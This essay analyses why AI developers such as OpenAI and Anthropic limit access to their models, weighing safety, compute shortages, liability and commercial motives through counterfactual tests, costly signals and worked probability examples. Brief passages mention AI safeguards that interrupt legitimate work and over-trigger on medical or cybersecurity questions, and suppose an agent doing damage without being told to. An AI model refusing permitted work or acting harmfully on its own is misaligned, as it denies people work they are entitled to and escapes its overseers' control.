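# Why AI developers restricted access to their models: safety, computing power, liability or business strategy

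## What developers restricted and the reasons they gave

Since 2019, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build large AI models have restricted who may use their models, how much, or for what. They have capped usage, run waitlists, confined AI agents to isolated parts of a computer and kept the models themselves private. A restriction is voluntary when no law or government order requires it. Developers have often explained their restrictions as safety measures, but critics say that scarce chips, fear of lawsuits, secrecy towards rivals and product strategy explain them better.

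A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights over a huge number of examples until the model's answers are good enough to use. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and can also retrain it to do things its developer tried to prevent. Running a trained model to answer users is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips, power and data-centre capacity. Inference continues for as long as people use the product, so every heavy user costs the developer money and may slow the service for everyone else at busy times.

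Most customers use a model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send it requests, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can count the requests, bill for them, refuse some and cut a customer off. But a customer who collects enough of a strong model's answers can train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the smaller distilled versions run on a personal computer. A rival who distills a model without permission gets some of the original's value at a fraction of the cost.

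### Four kinds of restriction

A rate limit caps requests, messages or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) over a given period. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a page for programmers, gives the example of a cap of 60 requests per minute, which the API may enforce as one request per second. In July 2025 Anthropic also announced weekly limits on its paid Claude plans, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. According to the notice, quoted in Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, some customers were running Claude Code, the company's programming agent, around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. Anthropic openly cited cost as a reason for the limits, calling such cases "very costly to support".

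Developers use waitlists and staged releases to control who gets access to a model and when. With a waitlist, people apply and the developer admits them at its own pace, as OpenAI did in 2020 with GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. A staged release opens a model to successive groups of users, though OpenAI used the term in 2019 for publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over several months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the usual safety argument that a small first group may find malfunctions or vulnerabilities before the model is widely available.

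O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI limited the June 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request, and that the company did not want this to become "the long-term default". According to the Winnipeg Free Press, in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), OpenAI also said that Sol did not cross its risk threshold but might carry unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and that this uncertainty was part of why it chose "a phased release". Sol is a borderline case of a developer choosing to restrict its own model, because the government requested the restriction but the president's executive order on vetting described participation as voluntary. Anthropic's withdrawal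 of two models that same month, including Claude Mythos 5, does not qualify, because a government directive compelled it.

A sandbox default is a preset limit on what an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer with little supervision, can do. For example, a coding agent might be able to edit the files in one project folder but not reach the internet until its user allows it. Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing as a way to prevent unexpected actions from causing unexpected harm, but add that it doesn't suit every job because some agents have to act directly in the world. This is the mildest of the four restrictions because the user can normally loosen it.

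Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and offer the model only as a service, as Anthropic does with Claude. Meta and DeepSeek have let anyone download the weights of their Llama and R1 models. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access across both approaches, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training data and code, without any conditions. The main difference is between offering a service and publishing the weights, because a developer can withdraw a service or repair it for everyone at once but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

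### OpenAI's three reasons

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI announced its first commercial product, an API that gave customers access to GPT-3. OpenAI later told the US telecommunications agency NTIA that it had eventually published the full weights of GPT-2 after seeing no significant misuse. It did not intend to publish GPT-3's weights, and OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons in a Q&A below the announcement.

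OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing its models. First, selling the technology would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have benefited from the weights, whereas an API might reach small businesses. Third, OpenAI could not predict how people might misuse the models, so it felt "inherently safer" to offer an API and broaden access over time than to publish a model, after which nobody could adjust access.

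Size is the weakest of the three reasons. It explains why OpenAI would build an API, but not why it would also withhold the weights. A developer can sell API access and publish the weights, as DeepSeek does with its v3 model. Revenue is a better explanation, because once the weights are public, other companies can host the model and charge for it. Customers reach Meta's Llama 3.1 through such companies' APIs, according to the comparison by Solaiman and colleagues. Misuse is a real explanation too, because publication can't be undone. The decision to withhold GPT-3's weights may well have been overdetermined, meaning that either the commercial or the safety motive would have been enough on its own.

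OpenAI acted on its safety reason by reviewing every application built on GPT-3 before launch, asking how open-ended it was, how risky, and who would use it. It was most wary of applications that would let people generate large amounts of text on demand. It said it would cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). A company that cared only about revenue would have had little reason to run a review that turned customers away, although one worried about its reputation might have. The Next Web remarked in *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), published the day the API launched, that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse but now wanted to sell the technology.

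### The official reasons for rate limits

Developers still give mixed reasons for their restrictions, including rate limits. OpenAI's current API documentation lists three reasons for these limits: preventing abuse, giving all customers fair access, and controlling the total load on its infrastructure. Its example of abuse is an attacker who floods the API with requests to overload it, so the limit protects the service from its users rather than protecting the public from the model. As OpenAI describes them, all three reasons stem from the limited capacity of its servers.

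Anthropic gives both misuse and capacity as reasons in the first sentence of its page on limits. It also cites fair distribution, accidental overspending and fraud, which is why new customers may start with lower limits. Both companies relax the limits for established customers. OpenAI does this automatically as a customer's total purchases pass certain thresholds, while Anthropic considers usage history and account standing. A record of payment and good behavior is some evidence that a customer is honest, but a business with limited stock would also give more to customers who buy more.

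Anthropic sets lower usage limits for Claude Fable than for Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model. At the lowest standard tier, a customer may send Fable 500,000 tokens a minute and Opus 5.5 two million. At the highest standard tier, the limits are four million and ten million. Anthropic does not explain the difference. It could reflect caution about a more capable model, or Fable could need more compute to answer each question.

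### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), written at the University of Oxford, makes the most developed safety argument for keeping a model behind an API. Shevlane describes a model as both a tool and information that people can copy and pass on. Publishing the weights gives people both. Structured access lets them use the tool without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it.

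Restricting access to a model takes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, through vetting, monitoring, rules and refusals. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the first set by retraining the model or building their own version. Without the second set, the first has little effect, because a user who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

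Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to argue against publishing a model with parts left out. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, while the rest could not generate any text. The omission did not separate good uses from bad ones. An API gives the developer a chance to do so, because the developer sees the requests and can change the rules later.

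Rate limits appear in both halves of the scheme. They restrict what any one user can do with the model, and they make it harder to collect enough answers for distillation, which Shevlane discusses as model stealing. A developer could therefore cap requests both for safety and for the commercial purpose of protecting a trade secret, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic spells out trade secret protection in its list of reasons.

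Shevlane's chapter describes the GPT-3 arrangement as "partly motivated by commercial factors" as well as by concern about harm. It also addresses the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers who have services to sell. Shevlane replies that open release lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access. I find the second point more important, but it requires an outside authority that can hold the developer to those standards, which a voluntary restriction lacks.

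### Available and accessible

Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has argued that the debate over "open" and "closed" models overlooks whether people can actually use what developers make available. She and her colleagues calculated that a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta gives away, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at about $25,000 each. At the model's original precision, the chips cost more than $300,000, not counting servers and electricity. Renting capacity is often easier, but many researchers still cannot afford to work with such a model. These costs lend some support to OpenAI's 2020 argument about model size.

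Almost anyone can use a closed model that is offered through a text box. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a May 2025 talk (Solaiman, 2025), includes the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck that January after working through his plans with ChatGPT. He needed neither the weights nor technical skill, so keeping the weights closed did not stop him, though it does leave the developer able to monitor such conversations and intervene. Anyone assessing a restriction therefore has to consider whom it stops and what it stops them from doing.

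### The dispute

One view is that the developers showed restraint. They held back some products that people wanted to buy, admitted users slowly, and turned customers away before they could be sure of the danger, because a published model cannot be recalled. Another view is that the developers were responding to ordinary business constraints and cited safety because it was the most flattering explanation. They could not have served everyone anyway, did not want to give competitors their weights, and were concerned about legal risk and their reputations.

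Bengio and colleagues write that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, which supports the sceptics. They also write that reputational, legal and commercial constraints push the leading companies to deploy their models safely, so a self-interested restriction may still protect people. The dispute is sharpest over Anthropic. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, raises the cynics' question of why the company would release any version of its Mythos model if the model is so dangerous. The essay finds Anthropic's conduct understandable but criticizes how the company justifies it.

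The two sides disagree about the deciding motive, the reason without which the developer would not have imposed the restriction, or would not have kept it. The stated reason is the one the developer gives in public, whether in a launch announcement, in documentation or in a system card, the report it publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. The two may differ, which matters to anyone who relies on the restriction because the deciding motive determines when the restriction ends. A waitlist that exists because of a chip shortage will end when the new data centre opens, whether or not the model has become any safer. One that exists because of a dangerous capability should last until the developer has safeguards that work, such as classifiers and refusals that block dangerous uses. An official who mistakes the first kind for the second may wrongly decide that no rule is needed, and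 the waitlist could then end before such safeguards are in place.

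## How to tell one motive from another

An outsider cannot see a developer's motives, but can apply a counterfactual test by asking whether the developer would still have restricted access if one reason were absent and everything else were the same. If not, that reason was a deciding motive. For example, a company might put a new model behind a waitlist and say it needs time to study misuse. If it would have let everyone in at once had it owned enough chips, computing power was the deciding motive. The company's concern about misuse may have been sincere, but it made no difference to the waitlist.

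A company's motive for restricting access can change, so it helps to ask separately why the company imposed the restriction and why it keeps the restriction today. For example, a company might start a waitlist because it is short of chips, learn of a serious safety risk from its first users, and keep the waitlist for that reason long after new chips arrive.

### When two motives are each enough

The counterfactual test fails when a restriction had more than one sufficient reason. If a chip shortage and the safety team's concerns would each have been enough to cause a waitlist, removing either one would leave the waitlist in place. Someone applying the test mechanically would wrongly conclude that neither reason mattered.

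When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how much the model would help anyone building frontier language models, meaning those at the leading edge. In the system card, which Stratechery quotes, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It added that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A company that feared an AI race would have wanted this limit, and so would one that simply disliked helping its competitors. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so either kind of company could have accepted it. Anthropic at first hid the limit from users and soon switched to openly handing such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, but this change doesn't show which motive it had.

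Two reasons can also each be necessary. A safety team might lack the influence to delay a launch by itself, and a chip shortage might be too mild to justify a delay alone, but together they could lead the company to delay. If either were absent, the company would launch on schedule, so both are deciding motives.

When any of several motives would have been enough to cause a restriction, it helps to ask what determined its size rather than why it exists. Suppose a company has enough chips to serve 10,000 people, but its safety team will accept only 2,000 (both numbers are invented). Either limit would have led to a waitlist, but the company stopped at 2,000 because of safety. It also helps to see what happens when capacity grows. If the company doubles its capacity and still admits only 2,000 people, a chip shortage can't be what keeps the other 8,000 out.

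In *Moral AI, Gated Access*, an essay about Anthropic, Kim rejects the search for motives altogether. Kim calls sincerity "the wrong test" and proposes tracking a company's public choices in sequence, because its intentions stay hidden. These choices include usage limits that vary by plan and by hour, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge not to train a model without guaranteeing adequate safety measures in advance.

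Kim is right that outsiders must rely mostly on a company's public choices, and that a series of choices is better evidence than a single event. But a customer who wants to know whether a limit will remain after the company gets more chips needs some idea of why it is in place. The counterfactual test doesn't depend on whether the company is sincere either, because a company can fully believe its safety policy and still cap usage because its servers are full.

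### Six things to check

If a single motive decided the matter, an observer should expect roughly the following:

| What to check | Safety | Compute | Legal and reputational risk | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the restriction? | New safeguards; a rival's release, if the fear was of a race | New chips or cheaper inference | A change in law or a court ruling | A rival's release or a new product strategy |
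| Does paying more lift it? | No, though vetting may | Yes | Only under a contract that shifts liability | Yes, except for competitors |
| Does it bind the developer's own staff? | Yes, if the model itself is the danger; less so if the danger is misuse by strangers | Partly, since staff use the same chips | Rarely | No |
| Does it vary by country? | Only where the dangers differ | Yes, with local capacity | Yes, with local law | Yes, with local competition |
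| Does it cover equally dangerous older models? | Yes | Only if they are costly to run | Yes, if they carry the same liability | No, if rivals already match them |
| Did the developer publish criteria for lifting it beforehand? | Yes, ideally as test results to reach | Seldom; perhaps a date for new capacity | Seldom, since promises create liability | No, since they would inform rivals |

Real companies will depart from these tendencies. The event that ends a restriction is usually the best evidence of the motive, but it comes last, often too late for the official or customer who had to decide whether to rely on the restriction. It can also be ambiguous. Once a rival has released a similar model, a developer that held its own back for fear of starting a race has no reason to continue, and neither does one that was only protecting a lead.

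Payment is quicker to check but easy to misread, because large customers pay more and are also easier to identify and hold responsible. A company that opens a risky model to banks but not to hobbyists could be selecting for money or for accountability. If the company admits a customer who offers more money but refuses any vetting, it probably didn't exclude the others for safety reasons.

Whether a restriction covers the developer's own staff depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. A company that fears criminals will misuse its model can consistently let employees use it freely. Free use would be odder for an agent that the company thinks might do damage without being told to. The US government's June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also quoted by Stratechery, barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive was not voluntary,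 but it shows what a restriction based on national security can look like. A shortage of chips would not explain a restriction by nationality that also applied inside the company.

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, described developers' decisions about access as ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed wanted companies to commit in advance to the conditions under which they would grant or revoke each kind of access for each group of users. When hardly any company does this, a lack of published criteria is weak evidence about any one company's motive. Published criteria are stronger evidence, because if a company names the test results it is waiting for, outsiders can check whether it keeps its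 word.

Kembery and Reed also point out that wider access can bring in more paying customers even when it helps malicious ones. Developers therefore often have a commercial reason not to restrict access, and an observer who assumes that commercial interests always favor restriction will overestimate how often profit explains it.

### Costly signals

A company with something to gain from looking responsible will say responsible things whatever it believes, so its statements are weak evidence of its motives. Scholars of international relations have long studied the same problem between states, which have reasons to mislead each other about their intentions. They look for signals that a bluffer would lose too much by sending.

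Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report of October 2023 from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down or failing to make good. The report distinguishes four types:

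- **Tying hands** means making a commitment in public, so that breaking it is embarrassing. A developer might promise to have its models tested.
- **Sunk costs** are part of the price from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, such as the continuing expense of verifying what an AI system does or of accounting for the chips in a data centre.
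- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can offset them over time depending on what it does next. Investing in models whose workings people can interpret is one example, since the work may later pay for itself.

The last two types come from Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an article on credibility in international politics.

A voluntary restriction can be evidence of a developer's motive if the developer gives something up to maintain it. A developer that publishes its criteria for lifting a waitlist gives up some freedom to change course, and it loses revenue every month that it turns away paying customers. However, only losses caused by the restriction itself count as evidence. A developer with no spare chips loses nothing by turning away customers it could not have served. An observer therefore has to judge whether the developer had spare computing power before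 treating the restriction as evidence of another motive.

Signals also get lost among a company's other actions. The CSET report's example is the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers interested in the model's risks received it well, but it was less successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", but its success alarmed competitors and helped set off the kind of rush that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. Google, for example, set up a "green lane" to get products through internal review more quickly.

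Restricting a model is also weaker evidence of a safety motive when it improves the developer's reputation. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a note on an article in TIME, reports that leading companies are increasingly restricting their most capable models, such as GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, because of risks in cybersecurity and biology. In 2022, holding back a model mostly made a company look slow, but by 2026 it could also advertise that the company had built something powerful. A developer with no safety concerns might want that reputation.

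Toner returned to the subject in August 2026, when OpenAI had paused and Anthropic had not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a positive sign. For Toner, the purpose of such pacing is to give laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it by choice or because they have to, rather than to impose a fixed delay. A pause of this kind is an installment cost, so it becomes stronger evidence the longer it lasts. Axios saw no assurance that either company would take enough time, given market pressure.

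### Claude's delay in 2022

The CSET report cites Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, as its example of a successful signal. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, in November 2022.

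Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classify the delay as an installment cost. In their view, Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue to encourage responsible norms in the industry, and did not expect to recover it later through a larger market share. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious personal interest in praising its competitor.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar account in a podcast in February 2026. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he said the company had feared setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* adds that Amodei believes delaying Claude's release gave the world a few extra months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

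Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue by holding back its chatbot in 2022, but it did not know that at the time. Hardly anyone foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, and even OpenAI launched ChatGPT without much fanfare. How costly a signal is depends on what the sender expects to lose when deciding. Anthropic knowingly gave up a chance of revenue whose size nobody could estimate, so its decision should not be valued at what the consumer market later turned out to be worth.

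Anthropic ended its delay after ChatGPT came out, which fits its stated reason for waiting, because holding back its own model could no longer prevent a race. The timing also fits a cautious business that wanted another company to test public demand for chatbots first. If Anthropic was short of chips, it would have had a third reason to wait, because research needs far less inference than a public launch.

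Anthropic's general practices provide some evidence of its motive. In the same 2023 document, the company said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to accelerate progress. A company that was only cautious about launching a product would have had less reason to withhold research, although a secretive one would have withheld it anyway. Both that document and Amodei's interview come from Anthropic, and both date from after ChatGPT's success, when the delay reflected well on the company. A public statement from the summer of 2022 that named the conditions for release would have been much better evidence. The delay is a moderately good sign that Anthropic would forgo a launch for safety's sake, but a weaker one than talk of a lost market suggests.

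### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have a standard account of how people with moral and selfish motives end up supporting the same law. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article Yandle wrote while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, takes its name from two groups that supported closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists did so on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did so because the laws shut their legal competitors for the day. Yandle had gone to Washington expecting industry to oppose costly rules, but he found that some companies were afraid of losing them.

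*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle's 1999 sequel, argues that durable regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists supply a public justification, and the bootleggers supply money and political effort. Under the counterfactual test, both motives are therefore decisive. The theory does not require anyone to be lying, and it treats the Baptists as sincere.

The theory helps tell the two groups apart by looking at the details of a rule. Bootleggers want to limit competition, so they support a ban on Sunday sales by legal shops but would not support a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle treats it as a clue when a rule is stricter for newcomers than for existing businesses. The US Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to clean its smoke with expensive scrubbers, even if it burned cleaner coal. Environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of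 high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner coal from the West. The AI equivalent is a safety rule that covers a company's new model but exempts an older one that is just as dangerous.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has applied the theory to AI. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, Confino (2023) reported Andreessen's argument that people with real fears about AI were the Baptists, and that large companies were using those fears to obtain what he called a "government-protected cartel". He argued that complying with regulation would require lawyers and lobbyists that startups could not afford, and that it would also protect the large companies from open-source models. Andreessen's firm would not say which companies he meant.

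The theory needs adjusting before it applies to voluntary restrictions. Bootleggers profit because the law restricts other sellers, but a developer that caps its own model restricts only itself, and its rivals can take the customers it turns away. So the simple accusation that a company restricts its model to suppress competition doesn't fit most rate limits and waitlists. It fits better when the restriction withholds something from competitors, as closed weights do, or when the company later lobbies for a law that would force its practice on everyone else.

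Yandle's example of the northern spotted owl shows how the second route can be profitable. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to protect the bird. Logging restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and the price of lumber soared. Weyerhaeuser's quarterly earnings rose 81% from a year earlier, to $86.6 million. The same set of rules had made the company richer, so its restriction would look like a costly signal only to someone who considered its own land alone. The cost of an AI developer's restriction likewise has to be weighed against whatever the developer gains from rules on its competitors.

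### A worked example with numbers

None of these checks is decisive, but each can shift the odds, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. The company and probabilities in the following example are invented. A developer has put a new model behind a waitlist. An observer considers safety and compute equally likely to be the deciding motive, so the odds between them are 1 to 1.

The observer then learns that customers on the most expensive plan can skip the waitlist. A developer worried about misuse would seldom allow this, so the observer puts its probability at 0.2 if safety was the deciding motive and at 0.6 if compute was. To update, multiply the old odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

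odds of safety to compute = 1 × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 mean a probability of 1/4, so safety has fallen from 50% to 25%.

Some months later the developer opens a large new data centre and keeps the waitlist anyway. That is what one would expect if safety was the deciding motive (0.8) and rather surprising if compute was (0.3):

odds of safety to compute = 1/3 × (0.8 ÷ 0.3) = 8/9

Odds of 8 to 9 mean a probability of 8/17, or about 47%. After two fairly strong pieces of evidence, the observer's estimate is almost back to its starting value. A journalist who had stopped after the first piece would have confidently reported that the developer restricted access because it lacked computing power.

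The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the observer had set the first pair of probabilities at 0.3 and 0.5, which is almost as reasonable, the final probability for safety would have been about 62%. The observer also has to choose the second pair in light of the first discovery, or they may count the same fact twice. For example, once the observer knows that premium subscribers can skip the waitlist, learning that several rich companies have skipped it adds little evidence.

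A larger problem is that the calculation allows for only two motives. Suppose the observer adds a commercial one, that the developer wants to keep the model exclusive, and gives each motive a starting probability of one third. A developer with the commercial motive would quite likely give access to the highest payers (say 0.6) and quite likely keep the model exclusive after the data centre opened (say 0.7). The probabilities are then 21% for safety, 24% for compute and 55% for commercial advantage. On the same evidence, the most likely motive is now one that the first calculation left out. A fuller version would also include the possibility that the developer had several motives, each enough on its own to explain the waitlist.

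### Common mistakes

Companies and their rivals both have an interest in how a restriction is explained, so it is a mistake to take either's word for it. Amodei has an interest in people believing that his company delayed a release for the public good and gave up a market by doing so. Andreessen co-founded a venture capital firm and sat on the board of Meta, an open-weight developer, so he had an interest in portraying calls for regulation as a plot against startups and open source. Either man could be right, but his testimony adds little because he had reason to give it whether or not it was true. Admissions that embarrass the speaker deserve more weight, such as Anthropic's acknowledgement in 2025 that its heaviest Claude Code users were too expensive to support.

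Timing alone also doesn't establish a motive. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its new models would trigger their safeguards less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that the company might publish its prospectus for going public within a week or so. The timing could suggest that Anthropic relaxed its safeguards to please investors. But OpenAI was also preparing to go public, though it was less far along, and that same season it warned customers that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. Pressure from a coming share sale therefore can't by itself explain both companies' behaviour.

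Anthropic may have built more accurate safeguards, which would reduce false alarms without increasing the number of dangerous requests that get through. The date of the prospectus can't show which of the two explanations is right, but figures on how many dangerous requests got past the old and new versions would help.

A company can sincerely hold a belief that is also profitable. In July 2026 The Next Web examined Anthropic's absence from an open letter supporting open-weight models. The company had a commercial grievance, since the White House had accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling Fable to build a model whose weights it then released. The article described the view that such technology should stay with a few accountable laboratories as coherent and also "extremely convenient", but added that this did not make the safety case wrong. Stratechery similarly argues that Anthropic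 sincerely believes in safety measures that happen to be good for its business.

People tend to adopt beliefs that make them money, and a company may attract employees who already hold those beliefs, so a company's sincere beliefs will often be profitable too. For someone deciding whether to rely on a restriction, the company's sincerity matters less than what it would do if acting on the belief meant losing money. The delay in releasing Claude is one of the few times Anthropic may have faced that choice, and it could not have known how much money the delay would cost.

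## Checking for a shortage of computing power

A shortage of computing power is the easiest of the four motives to check. Developers often admit to it, perhaps because it suggests that demand for their product is high. They also tend to announce new chips, so an observer can see whether a restriction loosens when the chips arrive.

### How inference uses up capacity

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and every token requires a new calculation with the model's weights. A chip can work on many users' answers together, but each open conversation takes up some of the chip's memory, and the answers slow down as the number of users grows. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, used the trade-offs in serving a model to explain why people were leaving DeepSeek's own app and API, despite the low price, for other companies that ran the same models. A developer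 also has to plan for its busiest hour, because it can't save unused computing time from Sunday night for Monday morning.

Agents have made the problem worse. Someone chatting with a model reads each reply before asking for another, whereas a coding agent can work for hours without pausing. Willison wrote in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (May 2026) that coding agents use vastly more tokens, and he put his own use at about $1,000 a month each with Anthropic and OpenAI at API prices. The cost of a token has been falling, but use has grown faster, according to *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* in Tom's Hardware.

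API customers pay for every token, so heavy use brings in more money, but subscribers pay the same fee whether they ask ten questions a month or run agents all night. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200 Pro plan because people used it much more than expected. *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Altman had chosen the price himself and expected it to make a profit.

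A developer that runs short of computing power can order more chips, but until they arrive it has four options. It can raise prices, which may send customers to a rival. It can cap use, which mostly affects the heaviest users, or make new customers wait. Or it can keep serving everyone but switch some people to a smaller model that gives worse answers. OpenAI used to switch ChatGPT subscribers to a smaller model when they reached their limit on the voice feature. According to its release notes (OpenAI, 2026), it replaced that system in September 2026 with daily limits of 3 hours on the Plus plan and 15 hours on the $100 Pro plan, and unlimited use at $200.

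A service can be profitable and still short of computing power. At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was "profitable on inference", as Willison (2025) quotes him, and also that it lacked the capacity to offer its best models. A higher fee solves the problem if heavy use is only expensive, but if the chips are already fully used, it only determines who gets to use them.

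### What a $200 subscription buys

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis reported buying one of each OpenAI and Anthropic subscription and running long programming tasks until it had used up the weekly limits. It then calculated what the same tokens would have cost through the API. Many people believed that a $200 plan bought at most about $2,000 worth a month, according to the firm's post, which tbreak (2026) quotes. SemiAnalysis found about $8,000 worth for Claude and $14,000 for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codesota (2026), a research site, lists the results for every plan:

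| Plan | Monthly fee | Most a subscriber could use, at API prices | Multiple of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20 |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20 |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 40 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 35 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 35 |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 70 |

These are list prices, which include a profit margin and help pay for training and staff, so they don't show what the companies spend. Codesota estimates the cost by assuming that the developer breaks even on a subscriber who uses the full allowance. OpenAI's cost would then be at most 200 ÷ 14,000, or 1.4% of list price. Codesota calls this assumption conservative, but it would be wrong if OpenAI loses money on its heaviest users, and Altman said in 2025 that the company was losing money on the Pro plan as a whole.

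A plan's profitability depends on how much of the allowance the average subscriber uses. The fee just covers the cost of inference when

multiple of the fee × cost as a share of list price × average share of the allowance used = 1

Suppose inference costs 10% of list price (an invented figure). A subscriber who uses the full allowance on the $200 Claude plan would then cost Anthropic $800 a month, and one who does the same on OpenAI's equivalent plan would cost OpenAI $1,400. Anthropic would still break even if its average subscriber used 25% of the allowance, and OpenAI would if its average subscriber used about 14%.

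A developer might set a cap that affects only a few people because those few can account for a large share of its costs. With the same invented figure, if 95 of 100 subscribers to the $200 Claude plan used a tenth of their allowance and five used all of it, the 95 would cost $80 each and the five would cost $800 each. The heaviest 5% of subscribers would then account for about a third of the total cost.

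The Claude estimate may also be unusually high. Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from 13 May, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). If SemiAnalysis ran its Claude tests after that date, the standard allowance was worth only about $5,300, or 27 times the fee.

List price matters more when the chips are fully in use. If API customers are waiting, Anthropic could sell them the tokens a subscriber uses, so the subscriber who costs $800 to serve may cost up to $8,000 in lost sales. Companies accept this partly because they are competing for users and partly, as Stratechery argues, because they want data on real use to improve their models. These are commercial reasons to keep subscription limits generous, so a sudden tightening is more likely to reflect a real shortage.

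### OpenAI's shortages, 2023 to 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it capped the number of messages that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could send and put API customers on a waitlist. In the announcement, OpenAI said it expected to be "severely capacity constrained" and would admit customers from the waitlist gradually "to balance capacity with demand". A subscriber complained in the forum thread *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4* that the cap had already dropped from 100 messages to 25. OpenAI later raised it to 50 messages every three hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI doubles GPT-4 messages for ChatGPT Plus users* suggested that a newer and possibly more efficient version of the model allowed the increase.

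The cap was later 40 messages every three hours. In another thread, *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, an OpenAI employee called message caps "mainly a factor of compute scarcity" and acknowledged that some subscribers were willing to pay for more. OpenAI could have charged them more, so the cap was also a pricing decision. But the company was giving up revenue, which it had little reason to do if it had spare chips.

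On 14 November 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting new Plus subscribers. Altman wrote that a surge in use after the company's developer conference had "exceeded our capacity", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023). OpenAI reopened sign-ups on 13 December (InfoKomputer, 2023). Altman thanked customers for their patience "while we found more GPUs", as TechRadar's *ChatGPT has now fixed a ‘major outage’* reported. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which OpenAI runs its models.

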